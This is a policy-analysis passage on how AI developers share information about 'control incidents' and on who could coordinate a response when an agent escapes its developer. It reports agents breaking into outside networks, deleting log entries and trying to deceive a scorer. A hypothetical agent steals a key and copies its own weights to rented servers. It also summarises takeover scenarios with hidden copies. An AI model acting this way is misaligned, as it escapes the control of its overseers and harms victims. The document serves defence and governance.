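Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the FMF in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six signed the sharing agreement. They exchange information through a channel that Meserole (2026), the FMF's director, described to Congress as private. The FMF also set up legal and technical arrangements meant to let members speak candidly without giving up intellectual property or breaking antitrust law.

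Anything a member shares has to fall into one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. The FMF's examples include jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and what methods they use.
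- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm. The examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations, detecting threats and preparing for incidents. For example, a member that hears about a new jailbreak may train its own model to resist it, but may not use information about a rival's model to build a more attractive product.

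The FMF deliberately keeps the scope narrow so that teams working on the same risk in different companies get information they can act on. It warns that a vague mandate produces a lot of noise and may keep warnings from reaching the people who most need them.

It is hard to tell how well this has worked. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 described the first year mainly as one of designing and setting up the system, with a focus on weapons and advanced cyber threats. In May, the Forum added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies and had helped produce resources against misuse. It gave no example of an improvement. It also gave no count of reports, so outsiders cannot tell how often members share information.

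### Whether a control incident fits

One way to test the agreement is to ask whether it would allow the developer in the French haulier's case to tell the other five companies that its agent had copied the haulier's records and deleted the evidence.

The "threats" category covers attacks on models. In this incident the model was the attacker, so the category would apply only if the agent had attacked another developer's model, for example by trying to copy its weights.

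"Capabilities of concern" fits better. The developer could report that its model can break into a company and hide the evidence without human help, which involves both autonomy and offensive hacking. However, other developers already test whether their models can break into networks. They would not know that this model did so during a routine programming job, which is a fact about its behaviour more than its capabilities. The behaviour could arguably be called a "weakness" that compromises the model's intended functionality, although all the FMF's examples of weaknesses involve people attacking or tampering with a model.

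Much of what went wrong in the summer of 2026 does not fit any of the categories. On-call staff let a run continue after a true alert, an evaluator's test machines had a live internet connection, and an automatic stop failed. These were faults in the organisations and equipment around the models. A competitor could apply the lessons from these faults fastest, since it can check its evaluator's network settings in an afternoon but may need months to retrain a model.

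The nine permitted uses are also restrictive. Members may use shared information to improve their response plans "in advance", which does not clearly include helping with an incident already under way. Warning a victim is not among the permitted uses. If a member learned through the channel that a rival's agent had entered a hospital's network, it could improve its own monitoring, but nothing on the list clearly allows it to warn the hospital.

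Members may read the agreement more liberally than this, but the public evidence from July gives little sign that they do. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed it. OpenAI had learned by 5 July that its agents had taken control of an internal server, yet Anthropic began checking its own tests only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public announcement. The timing suggests that the announcement prompted Anthropic's search, rather than a warning through the private channel, though members may have exchanged warnings that they have never mentioned publicly.

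The FMF does not appear to have changed the agreement since. In May it was working to bring in other developers and to explore sharing with governments, but its *Publications* page listed no new members and no wider scope in September 2026. The FMF's next major proposal was about jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale, open for comment until 21 December, that scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four questions: how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The last two questions do not apply to a control incident, because it involves no attacker.

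### The exchange proposed in August 2026

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face incident. By August the alliance had more than 120 members, including Microsoft, Cisco, Dell and the French developer Mistral. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* announced that Amazon and Visa had joined. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, has run the alliance since September.

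On 4 August the alliance published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The exchange would collect confidential reports of incidents and near-misses, look for recurring failures, and publish controls and tests that anyone could use. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), Hugging Face, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft the plan. Hugging Face's role makes SAFE unusual among these schemes, because the company was itself the victim of an incident.

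Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out what members would have to report:

- an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation
- an AI system breaches confidential information
- an AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation
- certain near-misses.

The draft's duty to report would apply regardless of anyone's intent. Believing that an environment was simulated "may explain an incident" but does not remove the duty. The Anthropic case would therefore be reportable, even though the models' instructions described a simulation, because the targets were real. The duty also seems to cover an agent hijacked by hidden text on a web page, which the US agencies exclude from their definition of a control incident. But the draft's list does not include an agent that takes over its own developer's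 server, unless SAFE treats that as a near-miss.

Under the draft, members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they would have 72 hours to notify customers of a "credible" exposure of data. A confidential report would go to the exchange within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and an update on repairs within 90 days.

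These deadlines would have made little difference to the best-known disclosures of July, assuming that they run from when a developer identifies the incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on Monday 20 July, so its report to the exchange would have been due on Friday 24 July, three days after it told the public. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, so its report would have been due on 30 July, the day it disclosed them publicly.

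The rule on near-misses could have mattered more. On Sunday 5 July, OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. If SAFE had existed and counted this as a near-miss, OpenAI's report would have been due by Thursday 9 July, two days before the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's machines. For the report to prevent this, someone at the exchange would have had to read it immediately and persuade OpenAI to stop tests it had already restarted. That is a lot to expect in two days, but as it happened, no outsider had the chance to intervene.

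SAFE still appears to be only a proposal. The front page of the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed the draft as open for comment in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* covers the alliance's December news about a set of tools for testing models' security and does not mention SAFE.

Its larger problem is that the four companies behind the roughly 30 cases in TechRadar's count have not joined. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not members. Asked about OpenAI, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, said that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, which explains little about OpenAI's absence. The four may also have commercial reasons to stay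 out. The alliance promotes AI models that anyone can inspect and run, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to models that they do not release. Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face, and Weatherford said that Nvidia was trying to get ahead of the debate on regulation. A developer might well hesitate to send its most embarrassing records to a body with this history, even if the Linux Foundation now runs it.

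### How the two designs compare

| | FMF agreement | SAFE draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In use since March 2025 | Proposal |
| Participants | Six companies | Alliance members, with AI developers, cloud providers, researchers and infrastructure operators invited; governments as observers |
| Openness | Private channel; the FMF publishes general results | Confidential reports, followed by public findings where appropriate |
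| Speed | No public deadline | Four business days to the exchange, 30 days to a preliminary public report |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; no public penalties | No enforcement role; the stated aim is learning |
| Near-misses | Members may share them if they fit a category | Members would have to report certain kinds |

Most of the companies that need to share incident information belong to the FMF, but SAFE better describes what they need to share. The FMF's members could probably improve sharing most quickly by adding control incidents and near-misses as a fourth category and adopting SAFE's four-day deadline. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both bodies and could propose the change. It would need no new organisation, but it would still leave out every developer outside the FMF's six members, including all those in China.

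### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter on cyber defence. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the letter's main message is that organisations have only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. The signatories made no specific commitments, including on cooperating over incidents.

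*A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a letter published by OpenAI, makes recommendations to organisations in general, security companies and technology partners, governments, and frontier AI companies. It asks the AI companies to give defenders access to models, money, training and practical help. It also asks them to share what they know about monitoring, and to pass tools, playbooks and "credible threat assessments" to governments, security partners and the people who maintain open-source software. It does not include other AI developers among these recipients. The letter doesn't ask companies to disclose their own incidents, and it doesn't mention that models belonging to two of its main signatories had broken into other organisations that summer. It also doesn't name any sums of money, as The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026)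 points out.

One of its recommendations, that AI companies make their agents' identities "traceable and accountable", would help with control incidents. For days, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. If it had known, it could have called OpenAI while OpenAI's tests were still running. Kara wants regulation to require more reliable attribution of this kind.

### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

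A company that describes its own incident to others takes several risks. The most concrete is a lawsuit, since a victim's lawyers could use a clear account of what the agent did and which warnings staff missed. A regulator could also use the account to show that the company knew about a problem before reporting it.

Sharing incident information could also expose trade secrets. The most informative evidence about a control incident is the agent's instructions, its reasoning and the rewards it received in training, and a rival could learn a good deal from these about how the developer builds its models. Sharing could also hurt the company's reputation with customers and investors. Weatherford conceded that someone in each company will always ask whether sharing is best for that company.

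Even a company that fears none of this has a weak incentive to share. Suppose that writing up an incident costs a company $1 million in staff time and legal risk, and saves five other companies $500,000 each. The report saves the others $2.5 million in total, but the company that wrote it gets none of that. If all six companies share one incident each, every company gains $1.5 million after costs. But a company that shares nothing while the other five share gains the full $2.5 million.

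In a group of six developers, members may notice that one of them never contributes and stop sharing information with it. Such exclusion works less well for incidents than for jailbreaks, because outsiders often discover jailbreaks, while a developer may be the only one who knows that its agent overstepped. The other members cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding incidents, has failed to look for them, or has had none.

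Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy head of information security, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" against SAFE and that companies wanted to share. This may be true of the alliance's members, but most of them do not train the most capable models and so would have few control incidents of their own to report.

Some of the obstacles are practical. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that organisations ask for different information and classify harm in incompatible ways, and that reporting a flaw to one developer doesn't make it any faster to report it to the next. Engineers who have just spent a week on an incident are unlikely to fill in several different forms about it.

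### Legal protection, anonymity and a neutral host

SAFE's supporters take as their model the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots and others use to report mistakes and hazards to NASA. TinyFish, a software company's newsletter, attributes the system's success to three features: NASA rather than the aviation regulator holds the reports, people who file qualifying reports are spared penalties, and NASA removes identifying details before entering a report in the database.

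SAFE has no equivalent of the second feature. Axios reports that the draft contains no formal safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that disclose voluntarily. An industry group could not create one on its own, because only lawmakers and regulators can waive penalties. Kara recommends that they test safe harbours in pilot schemes. Deciding what to protect is difficult. The haulier should still be able to sue over its stolen records and use the developer's original logs to prove its case. It has a weaker claim to the analysis the developer wrote for other companies, because the developer might never have written it without protection. A sensible safe harbour would therefore cover the shared report and any honest mistakes in it, but not the underlying event or a deliberate attempt to conceal it.

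Reports are harder to keep anonymous in AI than in aviation, because there are many pilots but only a handful of companies that train the most capable models. Three of these companies have used the same outside evaluator, and an anonymous report of a fault in its tests could only have come from one of its clients. Removing more detail would better protect the reporter, but other developers often need to know about the model's training and the software around it.

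SAFE's designers have made this problem worse by combining two parts of aviation safety that are normally separate, incident reports and flight recorders. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent is like a flight recorder, and that security experts should be able to examine it after an accident. In aviation, NASA's system collects short written accounts, while the recorders go to official crash investigators. Written accounts are fairly easy to make anonymous, but a complete recording of an agent's instructions, reasoning and actions will usually reveal whose agent it was. The exchange could avoid this by circulating short accounts and leaving the recordings with the developer or an outside investigator.

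Anonymity works best for near-misses, because there is no victim who might identify the developer. These reports may also be the most useful. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), argues that nobody hears about an agent that probes a boundary and fails to cross it, whereas a breach makes the news anyway. He adds that the usual system for disclosing software flaws does not suit agents, because there is often no patch to issue for their misbehaviour and no signature to search for.

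Neither existing body is a clearly neutral host. The FMF belongs to the companies that would be reporting. The Linux Foundation has no AI model to sell, but Nvidia started the alliance that it runs. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. That body would have the same weakness as the FMF if it took on this work. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine cases from safety-critical industries, treats who receives reports and whether reporters stay anonymous as separate choices. A host that developers do not trust could receive reports with the names already removed. One they trust could know the names and ask follow-up questions, which would produce better information, but no such host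 exists yet.

### Who would be left uninformed

The obvious objection to confidential sharing is that it benefits developers most. Kara notes that the public found out about the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own announcements. With a private exchange, a developer could tell its competitors about an incident but not the victim or the public, and still claim to have acted responsibly.

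This criticism of the FMF's agreement is fair, because the agreement has no public provision for notifying victims. SAFE does better because members would have to notify affected organisations separately and first. But it requires a public report only "when appropriate", and a company's lawyers can nearly always find a legal or investigative reason to wait.

However, some confidentiality protects victims. A public report that named the haulier before it had repaired its network would invite criminals to try the same thing. Developers should therefore decide separately what to tell the victim, other developers and the public, since very little has to be kept from all three for long. The victim needs everything about its own systems immediately. Other developers need to know how the agent behaved and how to check for the same problem. The public should at least learn that an incident happened,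 when, and roughly how much harm it did.

Developers can also publish findings that they fear will reflect badly on them. After its own incidents, Anthropic tested two newer models in a simulated copy of one of the scenarios and published the results. Both newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than the earlier model, but still at rates that Anthropic considers concerning.

### A record that other developers could use

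A shared record should let a reader at another company decide within minutes whether the same thing could happen there. The table shows a possible record for the haulier's case. The developer discovered the break-in on a Tuesday and files this version the following Monday, when a report to SAFE would be due. "Members" are the other companies in the exchange.

| Field | Entry | Who sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
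| Version | 2. Version 1 listed customers in France only; some are in Belgium | Everyone |
| Reporter | Name held by the host | Host, haulier |
| Type | Control incident. High confidence that nobody directed the agent to do this | Everyone |
| System | New version of a model already on sale, under test; able to run code and use the internet | Members |
| Task and limits | Speed up a delivery-planning program. The full instructions are attached; they did not mention outside systems | Members |
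| What the agent did | Entered a haulier's network, copied 2,000 customer records to a rented server, deleted entries from the developer's log | Haulier and members in full; public in outline |
| Timeline (UTC) | Entry Monday 18:05; noticed Tuesday 16:20; agent stopped 16:35; haulier told 17:30 | Everyone |
| Containment | Agent stopped and its credentials cancelled. The haulier is still checking one server | Haulier, members |
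| Still unknown | Whether anyone else downloaded the records | Everyone |
| Suspected cause | Training rewarded speed and ignored where the agent got its data. Moderate confidence | Members |
| Repeat tests | Overstepped in 3 of 500 runs in a sealed copy; the version on sale, in 0 of 500 | Members |
| Check to run now | Compare network records with agents' logs for the past 90 days and look for transfers missing from the logs | Members |
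| Evidence kept | Weights, transcripts and network records, for two years | Haulier, members |
| Withheld | Details of the weakness in the haulier's network, until it is repaired | Everyone sees this line |

Several fields address problems that hindered outsiders in 2026, such as the missing prompt in OpenAI's technical report and first accounts that understated an incident's scope. A version number lets a developer report early and openly correct the report later. Without the line for withheld material, a reader may mistake a partial account for a complete one.

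The repeat tests help other developers decide how many times to test their own models. Three oversteps in 500 runs is a rate of 0.6%. A developer whose model overstepped at that rate would need about 500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one overstep, so 20 runs without one would be almost no evidence that its model behaves better. For the same reason, finding no oversteps in the version on sale is weaker evidence than it looks.

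Anthropic reported another limitation of such tests in its own follow-up. Its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, Anthropic is cautious about what this means for real systems. A developer should therefore give more weight to the check of past records, which shows what its agents have already done in real systems. It can run that check the same day, even if it doesn't accept the suspected cause or know which competitor sent the report.

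## Who would run a joint response when one developer cannot contain the system

A warning from another developer helps a company check its own systems, but it can't stop an agent already running on machines the agent's developer does not own. Stopping that agent requires help from other organisations, some of which may never have dealt with the developer.

Suppose a Californian developer is testing a model that manages servers. On Saturday night, one of its agents finds an access key belonging to a Danish company that sells hotel-booking software. The agent uses the key to rent ten servers in Ireland from a large cloud provider, copies the model's weights onto them and starts a second copy of itself there. The developer notices an hour later and stops everything on its own machines within a minute, but the copy in Ireland keeps running. Everyone at the Danish company is asleep, and to the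 cloud provider the copy's activity looks like ordinary work by a customer who pays on time.

| Organisation | What it can stop | What it cannot stop | Where authority is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Every copy on its own machines | The copy in Ireland | It does not own the cloud account, so it can only ask |
| Cloud provider | The ten servers, or the whole account | Copies at other providers | It can probably suspend a customer for abuse, but has only a stranger's word that there is any |
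| Network operator | Traffic to and from the servers | The model, which keeps running | It cannot easily pick out the agent's encrypted traffic and has no order to block it |
| Danish company, which issued the key | New actions with that key | Servers already running, or new keys the agent has made | It controls only its own account |
| Government | Whatever its laws or courts let it order | Machines outside its territory | The developer, the servers and the key's owner are in three countries |

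Cancelling the key is the obvious first step, but cloud servers generally keep running after the key that started them is cancelled. Only the cloud provider can switch the copy off directly. The provider has good reason to hesitate, because a stranger who phones on a Saturday night and asks it to shut down a customer's servers may well be an attacker. Suspending the whole account would leave 300 hotels unable to check anyone in on Sunday morning, but stopping only the ten servers may miss others that the agent has started.

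The order of the steps matters too. If the Danish company cancels the key first, the copy may detect this and move elsewhere before the provider acts. Deleting the servers would destroy evidence. The provider could save an image of each server first, but the image would contain the weights of an unreleased model, and some of the largest cloud providers are also AI developers. Somebody therefore has to convince everyone that the incident is real, put the steps in order, decide whether to disrupt the hotels, and keep the weights away from competitors.

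No one is currently responsible for running a joint response. Mengesha observes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) that a good response needs regulators, infrastructure operators, AI companies and cloud providers to work together, but none of them has authority across all the areas involved. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a model, would not help much when the developer has already stopped everything it controls.

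### Proposals for organising a response

Most published proposals would improve preparation without settling who is in charge. Somani and colleagues want developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures and governments to keep better track of computing resources. Tracking might help in the Irish case if it led the provider to question why a hotel-software company had suddenly rented ten servers built for AI. Somani and colleagues also warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They ask developers, government AI institutes and government departments to coordinate better across sectors and borders, but the three groups would still have to decide who leads.

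Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, are more specific about which US bodies should do what. They recommend making NIST's AI centre the lead agency for AI risks and having CISA update its incident-response playbooks with AI companies' help. The planned AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a body for exchanging security warnings, would include AI developers. Government, companies and non-profits would hold regular exercises together, and a permanent mechanism would review incidents. Officials would also discuss real-time response with other countries, including adversaries.

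A playbook like this could give the cloud provider a government phone number for checking that the developer's request is genuine. That would solve the most urgent problem on Saturday night at little cost. But the playbook would not give anyone the power to order a shutdown, because NIST writes standards and CISA mostly advises private companies.

China starts with more of the machinery in place. Its Emergency Response Law sets out four phases for handling emergencies, which authorities have used for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. A national standards committee has applied the same phases to generative AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, suggest measures for each phase:

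- **Prevention and preparedness:** developers tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, share information about threats, and set up channels to the authorities.
- **Monitoring and early warning:** developers test their models and watch for suspicious requests, while authorities and compute providers look for AI systems that are copying themselves.
- **Response and rescue:** developers suspend access to the model, compute providers cut off the hardware it needs to spread, and outside experts, vetted in advance, help with repairs.
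- **Recovery and reconstruction:** investigators look for failures without punishing the people involved, and staff rehearse past incidents and near-misses.

This plan gives compute providers a role before and during the emergency, as the Irish case requires. However, Zhang and colleagues develop the response phase less than the prevention phase, and they compare their interest more to fire-resistant building codes than to fire escapes. Current Chinese rules also deal mainly with harmful content and security, not catastrophes. Regulators have at least shown that they can act quickly within the state. After an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies.

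An early proposal by a single author, published in August 2026 to invite criticism, divides the first 72 hours of an incident among different decision-makers. The developer preserves evidence during the first six hours, and an independent evaluator checks the developer's account during the rest of the first day. On the second day, more experts assess the danger and officials decide how to respond. The proposal calls for a public statement by the third day.

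The useful idea here is to have technical experts establish what happened but not decide what losses other people should bear. An engineer can estimate the likelihood that a copy is running in the Danish company's account, but has no standing to decide that 300 hotels should lose a morning's business. The timetable, though, suits an investigation better than an escape. A copy with a working key could rent more servers many times before any officials met, so they would have to make some decisions in advance.

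Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a Scenario Response Registry containing a library of possible emergencies. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and contradictions. In the Irish case, the developer might plan to ask the cloud provider to suspend the servers, while the provider might plan to suspend a customer only at the request of a contact it has already verified. Each plan is sensible, but a reviewer would see that together they fail unless the provider has already verified the developer as a contact.

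A company can easily file a plan and then not follow it. Mengesha therefore suggests that companies post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act once their own trigger was met. For many triggers, only the company would know whether they had been met, so the bond might give it another reason to keep an incident quiet. The registry would work better for things that others can observe, such as how long a cloud provider takes to answer a request.

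Companies also have a reason to hold back if they don't know what others will do. Mengesha cites experiments in which players can avert a climate disaster only if they contribute enough money between them. When the players don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among those who want it to succeed. A registry could show each company what the others intend to do, but not how dangerous a model has to be before they must act.

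### When regaining control is costly, and when it is impossible

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, plans for something much worse than ten rented servers. He distinguishes situations where regaining control would be extremely costly, which need a response plan, from those where it would be impossible. Since no plan would help with the second kind, people have to act beforehand to make regaining control possible, even if extremely costly. He calls this preparation resilience. For example, engineers could give energy infrastructure a physical shutdown mechanism that only people can operate.

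He then divides the costly situations by cause. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. In an accidental one, neither people nor AI systems intend the result. For example, many agents might compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene, or a society might come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental cases and escalation for adversarial ones. Circuit breakers act automatically and are easy to reset. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. An adversary would wait for a reset, so under escalation, officials approve increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

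The framework sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Infrastructure disrupted | Adversarial: escalation | Accidental: circuit breakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | At most about one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, points where a person must approve the next step |
| 1 | Cloud regions, networks, robots | Cutting off networks and computing power, with international help | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
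| 2 | Power, production and other critical infrastructure | Shutting it down despite catastrophic damage, to prevent something worse | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Gruetzemacher expects most cases to involve either one data centre or a great many, because a system that has spread to a second or third has probably spread much further. If so, responders can't count on having time to escalate gradually.

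Even successful containment may leave copies behind. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights among thousands of household devices and installs a small program to monitor the news. When the program detects that governments are restoring the networks, it reassembles the model. Responders therefore have to remove the threat, a step he calls threat neutralization, before they relax containment.

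If responders have an independent 99% chance of finding each of 100 hidden copies, their chance of finding all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 99% sure of finding them all, they would need a 99.99% chance of finding each one. Gruetzemacher discusses a proposal for AI that hunts down other AI, but notes that such an AI would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. Replacing the affected networks and computers would be safer, but he doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage was already close to existential.

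The framework does not fit the Irish case well. Ten servers in one building belong in Class 0, and Gruetzemacher's example of a Class 0 incident is one the developer can easily end alone. In the Irish case, the developer needs help from at least one other company. The number of organisations needed for a response depends on who owns the machines and accounts, and it can be large even when the damage is small. For the kind of incident seen in 2026, planners may find a list of those owners more useful than a severity class.

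Responders are also unlikely to know at first whether a case is adversarial or accidental. OpenAI's agents in July had developed a shared message board that nobody planned, which looks accidental, and had tried to deceive the scorer, which looks adversarial. If responders mistake an adversarial case for an accidental one, they may reset the circuit breaker and let the system out again. They should probably keep the system contained until they know which kind of case it is, at least when containment affects only a few servers.

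Class 2 is the hardest part to accept. Shutting down power and production could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real. But his framework doesn't cover how to detect and verify a threat, and he concedes that responders may not reach that confidence quickly. He suggests that operators might need rules for shutting down without further orders if nobody can contact the people in charge. An ordinary communications failure could then trigger a catastrophic shutdown, and an attacker would have a strong incentive to fake such a failure.

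His case for resilience is stronger because it does not depend on recognising the emergency in time. Reserves of food, secure supplies of medicine and spare power capacity would reduce the harm from an emergency shutdown and also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. Gruetzemacher argues that they might also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. That is more speculative, since it assumes the system would weigh its chances of success.

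### Precedents from computing and nuclear power

Other industries have set up joint bodies after a failure that no single organisation could handle. None of the bodies in the table had legal power to give orders.

| | CERT Coordination Center | Conficker Working Group | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The Morris worm, November 1988 | The Conficker worm, first seen in November 2008 | The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, March 1979 |
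| Authority | Advice and coordination only | None of its own; some members controlled internet domain names | Pressure from peers and insurers, backed by a federal regulator |
| Funding | US Defense Department | No central budget; members gave time and services | Fees from nuclear plant operators |
| Result | A hotline and public alerts; a model for similar teams worldwide | Blocked most of the worm's instructions, but left millions of machines infected | Plants performed better, though regulation also became stricter |

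The Morris worm, a self-spreading program written by a graduate student, overloaded perhaps 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. Many administrators disconnected their machines for protection, which also cut off their contact with the people working on a fix. A friend of the student sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but they arrived too late to help. Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency had funded the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, with a telephone line that anyone could call at any hour.

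The organisations in the Irish case lack a telephone line and a list of verified contacts, and a government could fund both quickly. One team might not be enough, though. After another worm in 1989 showed how badly the new response teams worked together, they founded an international forum in 1990 to improve coordination. University researchers could take the Morris worm apart and work out how to stop it without its author's help, but only the developer knows much about an unreleased AI model, so an AI coordinator would depend on developers to explain what their systems can do.

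The Conficker worm is the closest match for a system that is already running on other people's machines. Each day, infected computers checked a list of 250 internet addresses for new instructions. Researchers worked out the formula that generated the list, so the Conficker Working Group could register or block the addresses before the worm's creators used them. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 top-level domains, such as .com and national codes. The group persuaded most of the registries that run those domains to help. But the new version also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another, and the creators used this route in April 2009. A later review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security found that the group's greatest failure was that it did not clean the infected machines.

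The group achieved a lot without formal authority because its members controlled something the worm needed. The nearest equivalent for an escaped model is probably the computing power that a few large cloud companies rent out, so those companies would have to be part of any joint response. But the group could run Conficker's formula in advance to work out where it would go next, and responders can't do that with an AI agent that may change its plan when something blocks it. The volunteers also had a few weeks to recruit registries, while responders to an agent might have only hours.

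The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) helps to prevent accidents but does not take over a failing reactor. Operators of US nuclear plants had set it up by the end of 1979 to inspect one another's plants, because they realised after Three Mile Island that another accident anywhere could threaten them all. INPO gives each plant a confidential rating, which company chiefs see and insurers use when setting premiums. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the industry added two stores of pumps, generators and other emergency equipment, with a plan to deliver them to any US plant within 24 hours.

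Inspection by peers could suit AI, where a handful of companies run similar tests and one company's scandal affects them all. But when American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect their nuclear plants, most had local monopolies, so a plant operator lost few customers by helping another. AI developers compete directly and would have to let rivals inspect their most valuable work. Nuclear operators also knew that a regulator could close a plant if INPO failed to improve it. No agency has a similar power over US AI developers, so an AI version of INPO might struggle with a member that ignored its advice.

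The stores of equipment may be easier to copy. The AI equivalents would be replacement servers, spare credentials for essential services, and outside experts who have already passed security checks. If the hotels' software could move to a clean account within an hour, the cloud provider would have much less reason to delay suspending the old one.

### What exists now

NIST is the closest thing the United States has to an organiser. Its Internal Report 8621, published on 2 November 2026, summarises a May workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and other groups. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to follow up with an SI Incident Management Community of Interest, where organisations would share lessons and possibly hold exercises.

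NIST also plans to convene Task Group 8, part of its AI consortium, where organisations that build and test highly capable agents would discuss monitoring, containment and incident response. ExecutiveGov reports that the group's members have already commented on the October practices, so it is at least partly active. NIST has set no deadlines for the work that follows from the report.

These groups could produce good plans, and Task Group 8 brings together some of the right people. But both are forums for discussing incidents, and neither appears designed to take the cloud provider's call on Saturday night. The CERT Coordination Center began with a telephone line, and NIST could give the task of answering such calls to CISA or another operational agency while NIST continues to work on standards.

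Some organisations have begun to hold exercises. In 2024, CISA held two on security incidents involving AI, with AI companies and other agencies, and the Institute for Security and Technology ran its own on loss of control in 2025. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. CISA is also preparing a wider programme for infrastructure operators. MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises* reports that it will help them practise isolating compromised systems and restoring essential services after a cyberattack. The programme would train operators in some of what Gruetzemacher means by resilience, although it is not about AI.

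None of these appears to have tested whether several companies can work together to stop a real copy of a model. Such a test would be fairly simple. A developer could place a harmless program on rented servers in a partner's account, call the cloud provider without warning at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, and time how long the program takes to stop. Both companies would learn more from discovering that the provider needs nine hours to find someone with the authority to act than from a day of discussion.

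The most important new channel is between the United States and China. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that it would set up both a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

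A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick message could explain that nobody had ordered it. The officials might doubt the message, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Including logs and technical details would make it more credible but might also reveal how the model works.

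Using the channel to ask for help would be harder. If the ten servers had been in Shanghai instead of Ireland, the developer would have needed the US government to tell China exactly where to find the weights of an unreleased American model. China could stop the copy and keep the weights. The US government might prefer to leave the copy running for a few more hours, especially if the copy seemed to be doing little harm. The two governments could agree beforehand that the data centre's staff would cut the power and destroy the disks without copying them, but neither could easily check that the other had complied.

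### Why open weights defeat an off switch

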